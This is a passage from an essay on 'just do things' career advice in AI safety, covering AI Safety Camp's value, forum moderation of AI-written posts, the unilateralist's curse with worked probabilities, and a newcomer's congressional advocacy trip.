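AI Safety Camp is a harder case. It is a part-time online programme where teams of newcomers each work on a project proposed by a "research lead". The leads need not be established researchers, so the camp is close to an organised version of "you can just do things". It had 130 people working on 26 projects when its organisers published *This might be the last AI Safety Camp* (Remmelt and Linsefors, 2024), an appeal for money to keep it going.

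In the replies, Thomas Kwa, an AI safety researcher, thought there was a better than 30% chance that funders had a good reason for refusing. Of the papers the camp listed, he found only two from 2022 or later, one in a second-tier journal and the other at a conference workshop, although the previous camp alone had 52 participants. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, had assessed the 2023 round for the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants for this kind of work. Few of the research directions or leads excited him, and he thought the leads were much worse than in earlier years. He considered funding only the teams he liked, but there were so few that he recommended against a grant.

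A former participant who posts as Laplace, and who had given the camp €5,000, replied that the list contained only eight papers going back to 2018, so there was little decline to explain. Laplace was still working on research begun there two years earlier. Linsefors said that most of the camp's value lay in what people learned. She explained that the camp set a low bar on purpose because programmes such as MATS must sometimes reject people who deserve a chance. The camp also takes little time from well-known researchers, since its leads are mostly unknown people who are happy to have help. A weak project therefore mainly uses up the participants' own time. Linsefors regarded participants as adults who could read a project plan and decide for themselves, though one had told her they regretted joining.

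Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* gives some support to the organisers, who commissioned it. It estimates that 5–10% of participants plausibly become AI safety researchers, or six to thirteen of the 130. A preliminary figure put the cost at $12,000 to $30,000 per new researcher. Kwa objected that a few researchers do most of the valuable work, so an assessment should measure the research produced rather than count researchers. Linsefors agreed that this mattered, and that it was hard to know how far the camp's most successful alumni would have got without it. AI Safety Camp has since reported that projects begun there received $1.4 million in grants. Funders evidently thought some of them worth continuing, but the total doesn't show what the typical project was like.

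The dispute is partly about whether the camp is meant to produce research or to train people. It produced little research for so many participants, but it looks like a fairly cheap way to train them. A newcomer's solo project likewise looks better as training than as research, except that someone working alone has no team to learn from.

### Submissions written by AI

Since 2025, the people who run forums have also had to deal with weak posts that seem to be written by language models. LessWrong introduced a policy on AI writing that year because it was receiving more and more of them. First-time writers may not use any AI text. Established users were told to spend at least a minute on every 50 words, or 20 minutes for a 1,000-word post. An update in March 2026 required them to put AI-written text in labelled blocks.

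One LessWrong moderator described about a dozen obviously AI-written posts a day, which took 5 to 15 minutes in total to skim and reject, or about a minute each, as in the example of the researcher's inbox. The moderators can work that quickly only because they don't try to find out which posts contain a good idea, which the moderator said would take hours. Moderators of the EA Forum (2026) describe posts that look worth reading but contain only a couple of bullet points' worth of ideas, surrounded by repetition. In July 2026 they began using a detection program to label posts by how much of the text AI had written.

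Some established writers objected. One LessWrong user, who dictates drafts and has an AI tidy them, feared that LessWrong's label would lead readers to skip work he stood behind. A moderator replied that light editing of a dictated text needed no label. Another user, who had written two-thirds of a long series the same way, defended the method, but then reread the drafts, found them "basically useless" and began rewriting everything by hand. The drafts had seemed clear to the user, who already understood the ideas, but would have made little sense to anyone else.

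Academics report similar pressure. SocArXiv, a server where social scientists post papers before peer review, turned away most papers about AI for about three months from November 2025. Its director, Cohen (2026), says the pause was partly meant to relieve pressure on the moderators. Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’* (2026) reports that applications to twelve research funders rose by an average of 57% between 2022 and 2025.

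None of this shows that advice about agency causes weak submissions. People would have sent many of them anyway because AI makes writing easy, and most academics who apply for grants have presumably never read Hall. But easy writing does make the advice riskier when many people follow it. When a thoughtful email or a research post took days to write, fewer people sent one, and readers could infer something about the sender from the effort. Now that a polished draft takes minutes, readers learn much less from a quick look. For this reason, a grantmaker on the Effective Altruism Forum preferred applications that people write themselves. Grantmakers have to judge the applicant's abilities, and it is hard to tell whose reasoning is in an AI-written application.

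### Work as practice

People who recommend small projects can reply, as Rogero does, that early work is practice and need not be good. That is fair when the work takes little of readers' time and the writer gets honest feedback. Rogero's example, the policy memo, met both conditions because it was short and its readers expected it. A long, unsolicited post that a moderator rejects after a minute meets neither, since the writer learns only that it was rejected.

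But honest feedback takes up somebody's time. Friends will give theirs, but they tend to be kind, and the former product worker got her useful criticism from strangers. Beginners can get some of the feedback they need by criticising one another's drafts, without taking up senior people's time. They can also ask an AI first. One LessWrong user had a model respond to a draft as a certain kind of alignment researcher might, and reported that the post was much better but that they still hadn't published it.

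## When does acting without permission do harm?

A bad research post wastes a few minutes of its readers' time, but some mistakes spread much further and can't be undone. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy landowner in Australia, imported a dozen or two European rabbits, reportedly saying that a few rabbits could do little harm and might provide a touch of home. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. Many other people could have introduced rabbits before him, but almost none had.

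*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses Austin as an example of the unilateralist's curse. When any one of several well-meaning people can take an action alone, the action happens too often, because whoever is most optimistic about it decides. This can happen even if nobody is selfish or biased towards acting. Similarly, the highest bidder in an auction tends to be the one who has most overestimated what the object is worth.

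### The arithmetic

Suppose N people share a goal and are each considering the same action, which would in fact do harm. Each person estimates the action's value independently, with some random error, and acts if the estimate is above zero. If each person acts with probability p, the chance that all N hold back is (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one acts is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

Suppose the action's true value is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. A person then acts only if their error is greater than +1, which happens about 16% of the time. Each person alone is fairly reliable, but the chance that at least one person acts is about 58% with five people and 82% with ten.

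The worse an idea is, the larger a group has to be before someone in it is likely to act on the idea. If the true value is −2, each person wrongly decides to act only about 2% of the time, so the chance that at least one person acts is about 11% in a group of five and 90% in a group of a hundred. A growing field is therefore increasingly likely to include someone who will try a really bad idea, even if the newcomers are as sensible as everyone else.

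These figures assume that people's errors are independent, so they are probably too high for AI safety, where people read the same posts and talk to the same colleagues. Ten people may provide only three or four separate judgments. This overlap also makes it less useful to ask around, because people who share a mistake will confirm it to one another.

### How to lift the curse

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should become less likely to act alone, by just enough to cancel the bias. They describe three ways to do this.

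The obvious remedy is for people to share what they know before anyone decides. But this takes time, they may not know who else is considering the action, and they may still disagree afterwards. Sometimes they can't share the information safely, because the dispute is about whether to reveal it.

Someone who can't consult the others can raise their threshold for acting. Their choice matters only if nobody else acts, and in that case the others have probably judged the action harmful. They should therefore ask what the action would be worth if their estimate were the highest in the group. How far to raise the threshold depends on how many people could act. If good and bad actions are equally common and most have modest effects, the best threshold in the paper's model is 0.54 for two people and 1 for four.

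The third remedy is to "comply in action, defy in thought", which means following the group's decision while still believing it is wrong. The group might follow an existing law or custom, or hold a vote. If a vote is impractical, each person can imagine one and act only if they expect a majority in favour. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety, and the pause held until a conference the following February produced guidelines.

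The assumptions in the example above give these chances of error for five people:

| Rule | Somebody takes an action worth −1 | Nobody takes an action worth +1 |
|---|---|---|
| Each acts if their estimate is above 0 | 58% | 0.01% |
| Each acts if their estimate is above 1 | 11% | 3% |
| One person decides for all five | 16% | 16% |
| The majority decides | 3% | 3% |
| They average their estimates and act if the result is above 0 | 1% | 1% |
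| Any one of them can block the action | 0.01% | 58% |

Raising the threshold for acting alone removes most of the danger without any communication, but talking works better. Even letting one arbitrary person decide is much better than letting everyone act alone.

*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a LessWrong post, argues that the curse afflicts people who follow their first impression, a point that discussions of it often leave out. Fully rational people would treat the others' silence as evidence against acting. But this reasoning is circular. If everyone who likes the idea keeps quiet out of caution, their silence is no evidence about its merits, and each of them might as well trust their own judgment again. The solution is for each to act only some of the time. If fifteen scientists are each right three times in four about whether a paper would do harm, anyone who favours publication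 should publish with a probability of about 15%. A harmful paper would then still come out about 43% of the time, compared with 99% if everyone followed their own impression, and a good paper would stay unpublished about 18% of the time. A majority vote would go wrong less than 2% of the time.

Few people reason like this in practice. Lewis, Allen and colleagues (2024), in *It Only Takes One*, ran eight experiments with 1,518 participants, including elected policymakers, doctors and AI researchers. People often acted when their own information made the action look only slightly better than the alternative, even though others might have known more. They also disliked being solely responsible for a bad outcome, which held some of them back. The first tendency was usually stronger, so people acted alone too often. The reluctance to be responsible reduced the problem when only a few people could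 act and they knew the stakes were high. A newcomer who doesn't realise the stakes are high lacks that protection.

### Which career advice does this affect?

The unilateralist's curse is a serious problem only when an action affects other people, its effects are hard to undo, and several people are able to take it. Most of what people in AI safety mean by "just do things" doesn't meet at least one of these conditions. An organisation can decline an offer to mend its broken links. Someone who spends a month on a policy memo that nobody wants has mostly wasted their own time. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse*, an essay on campaigning for the welfare of AI systems, accepts that freedom to act alone can be good when mistakes are small and reversible, or when the person acting bears the downsides and everyone else gets the benefits.

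In the unilateralist's curse, one person is enough to do nearly all the damage. If somebody publishes instructions for making a dangerous virus, it hardly helps that ninety-nine others decided against it. A blog post containing such instructions would therefore be an example of the curse. An ordinary blog post would not, and neither is the crowded inbox, because any single email does very little harm.

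Lobbying and speaking for the field may qualify too, because a politician or journalist who meets one unconvincing advocate may be less willing to listen to the next. The essay on AI welfare describes a hypothetical case in which ten organisations are each deciding whether to turn the subject into a national political issue before the science is ready. If each has a 90% chance of seeing that this would be a mistake, there is still a 65% chance that at least one goes ahead. If criticism from colleagues and outsiders reduced each organisation's error rate to 3%, that chance would fall to 26%. These rates are made up, but they show why even reliable groups benefit from asking for objections before a campaign.

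*Stop Applying And Get To Work* urges rejected applicants to offer their help directly. One commenter, sanyer, argued that people can't simply get to work on lobbying or policy advocacy without the right network, skills and credentials, and that doing it without knowing what they are doing can be quite harmful. The post's writer replied that they mostly had in mind help that took few resources and carried little risk. Another commenter pointed out that the writer had gone into a form of policy advocacy by the route the post recommends.

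The writer conceded that this did not answer sanyer, since they might themselves be an incompetent beginner "like a chimp with a hammer". Their safeguards were to learn from others, to look for quick feedback before trying anything costly, and to take criticism seriously. They also counted on sensible people to tell them if their work was doing harm, and would assume until then that they could "just do things".

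Going ahead unless someone objects is a reasonable rule for small projects, where a mistake can be noticed and the person can stop. It is less safe for advocacy. Critics can only object to plans they have heard about, and they may be too busy or too polite to say anything. Their complaints can also come too late, such as after a meeting with a politician has already happened.

### Fifty meetings in Congress

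*Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk* is a conversation between Akash Wasil and another LessWrong user, hath, about a real attempt at such advocacy. Wasil had begun working on AI policy in March 2023 at the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation. He was helping to draft its response to a government request for comments on AI, and wondered what policymakers would make of his ideas. When he asked other people in AI governance, he found that the vast majority had never spoken to congressional staff.

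Wasil consulted between ten and twenty of them before going. Most thought such meetings were important and neglected but were unsure what to advise. Several encouraged him, especially if he used particular tactics. One fairly prominent person explicitly told him not to do it. The trip was his own idea, but his employer approved it. He had little policy experience, so he read books about Congress, rehearsed meetings with policymakers he already knew and asked them for blunt criticism. He planned to hold a few meetings first and arrange more only if those went well.

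Wasil sent a short email to many technology staffers, and in May and June he had about 50 to 70 meetings. Staffers were more open to talk of extinction than he had expected, and many were grateful to have someone explain the basics of AI. About one office in ten was interested in introducing legislation or taking a central role in someone else's. He found about four staffers who cared a lot about extinction risk and were well placed to help with a bill. He thought finding these allies was probably most of what the trip achieved, and he later introduced several of them to the founder of a new advocacy group, the Center for AI Policy.

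Rumours spread that he had acted unilaterally. He disagreed, but wished he had written down his reasoning, the risks he knew of and the people he had consulted, and sent this to others beforehand. He also wished he had brought draft legislation, because staffers kept asking for it.

By the standards of the paper on the unilateralist's curse, Wasil did most things right. He shared information, began with a small trial and found no majority against him. Most of those he asked were undecided, so deferring to the middle of the group would not have required him to stay at home. If he had let the one clear objection stop him, he would have made the opposite mistake of letting one person block something the others did not clearly oppose. But the opinions he collected were weak evidence, since most people in the field had never tried what he was proposing.

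The outcome is harder to judge because, as Wasil himself notes, staffers are supposed to be kind and would never tell him that he had wasted their time or put them off AI safety. A commenter on *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk* who had tried policy work in Washington in 2018 added that offices hire many staffers for their skill at pretending to listen. The commenter also thought that Wasil had paid too little attention to the committees and their chairs, who hold much of the power. Wasil had usually put loss of control over AI in a longer list of dangers, and later thought that he should have emphasized it more. The known benefits are modest and no particular harm has come to light, but the account comes from Wasil, who has the most reason to think well of the trip.

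### When everyone defers

In the last row of the table, any objector can stop a project. An action worth +1 is then blocked 58% of the time, exactly as often as a harmful one goes ahead when everyone is free to act. Bostrom and colleagues count this as the same curse in reverse, and give vetoes in the United Nations Security Council as an example. If any one person could veto a project in AI safety, almost nothing would go ahead. Karnofsky warns in his career advice on Cold Takes that whatever people do in this field, somebody will almost certainly consider it useless or even harmful.

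Wasil thought Washington's AI safety community had made this mistake. He accepted that socially inept newcomers could damage existing work, but found the culture too dismissive of new efforts and believed it had slowed them considerably. He wanted experienced people to give newcomers tips and describe specific risks. In 2026 the head of a think tank that does this kind of outreach argued in *The current bottleneck is political will* that policymakers were briefly paying attention but still worried about the wrong risks. The writer admits to having a stake in the matter. Still, if the opportunity really is brief, spending a year waiting for agreement has a downside that the model leaves out.

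*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, another LessWrong post, argues more broadly that a general rule of conformity would add another obstacle to progress, since people already have plenty of reasons not to act alone. These include loyalty to friends, fear of punishment and the difficulty of finding a better way to do things. The post cites people such as Harriet Tubman and Oskar Schindler, who did great good by defying those around them, and concludes that anyone who wants to stop a project should base their argument on specific harms.

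"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" accepts that unilateral action may have done more good than harm over history, though it suggests that people may remember the successes better than the failures. One of its examples is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. If other pressures already make people too timid, the curse may push them closer to the right level of boldness.

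The historical examples are also weaker than they look. The unilateralist's curse concerns people who want the same thing, but a commenter pointed out that many of those who kept the Pentagon Papers secret had been involved in the conduct the papers exposed. Their disapproval was therefore poor evidence that leaking was wrong. A newcomer to AI safety has better reason to listen to objections from colleagues with the same aims. Asking objectors to name a specific harm is still a good rule, because the newcomer can then check it. The main exception is dangerous information, where an honest explanation might reveal what the objector wants to keep secret.

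People can also defer to a group in what they do and still disagree with it. Another commenter summed this up as "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally". A group that discourages unusual opinions loses the independent judgments that make a vote useful.

### Private violence

None of the career advice recommends violence, but someone who feared AI threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house. Eliezer Yudkowsky condemned such attacks in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026). Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, believes that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, so some critics say that his views imply violence.

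He answers that it would not work. If one executive or researcher disappeared, another would take over, and if one company closed, its rivals would buy the chips. Only a worldwide ban could prevent the disaster, and attacks make a ban less likely because they reduce public sympathy for the movement. He does want states to enforce an international treaty, by force if necessary, arguing that people can know the rules in advance and avoid the punishment.

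A commenter who had reviewed research on protest was 80% confident that violent protest doesn't work, but only 40% confident that it is counterproductive. These estimates support Yudkowsky's claim that violence is futile more than his claim that it backfires. The moral objection to violence depends on neither claim, and would remain even if most of the movement approved. The remedies for the unilateralist's curse therefore don't help here, because they are meant for choosing among actions that a decent person could consider.

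### Questions to ask first

The first thing to ask about a lawful, well-meant project is whether anyone can undo it. A writer can correct a mistaken blog post the next day, but if a journalist quotes a newcomer as the voice of AI safety, few readers will see a later correction. When part of a plan is reversible, it makes sense to start there, as Wasil did with his first few meetings.

It also matters who would be harmed if the project went wrong. People who risk only their own evenings don't need anyone's agreement, but a person who might damage a relationship that other advocates have spent years building should speak to those advocates first, and give their objections more weight than those of people with nothing to lose.

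The next question is who else could have done it. A rough answer is enough, since the case for caution is already strong when four or five people could have. A newcomer with a skill or contact that nobody else has can learn little from other people's inaction, but one whose letter to a senator could have been sent by hundreds of others may learn a lot from it.

The newcomer can then ask why others who were in a position to act have not done so. Ngo's career advice assumes that nobody has got around to it, while the unilateralist's curse arises when others have considered the idea and rejected it. Both happen, and the quickest way to find out which is to ask two or three of those people. If they say they meant to act but never had time, the newcomer can go ahead. If they say they tried last year and a senator's office stopped answering their emails, the newcomer has a specific problem to solve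 before writing to anyone.
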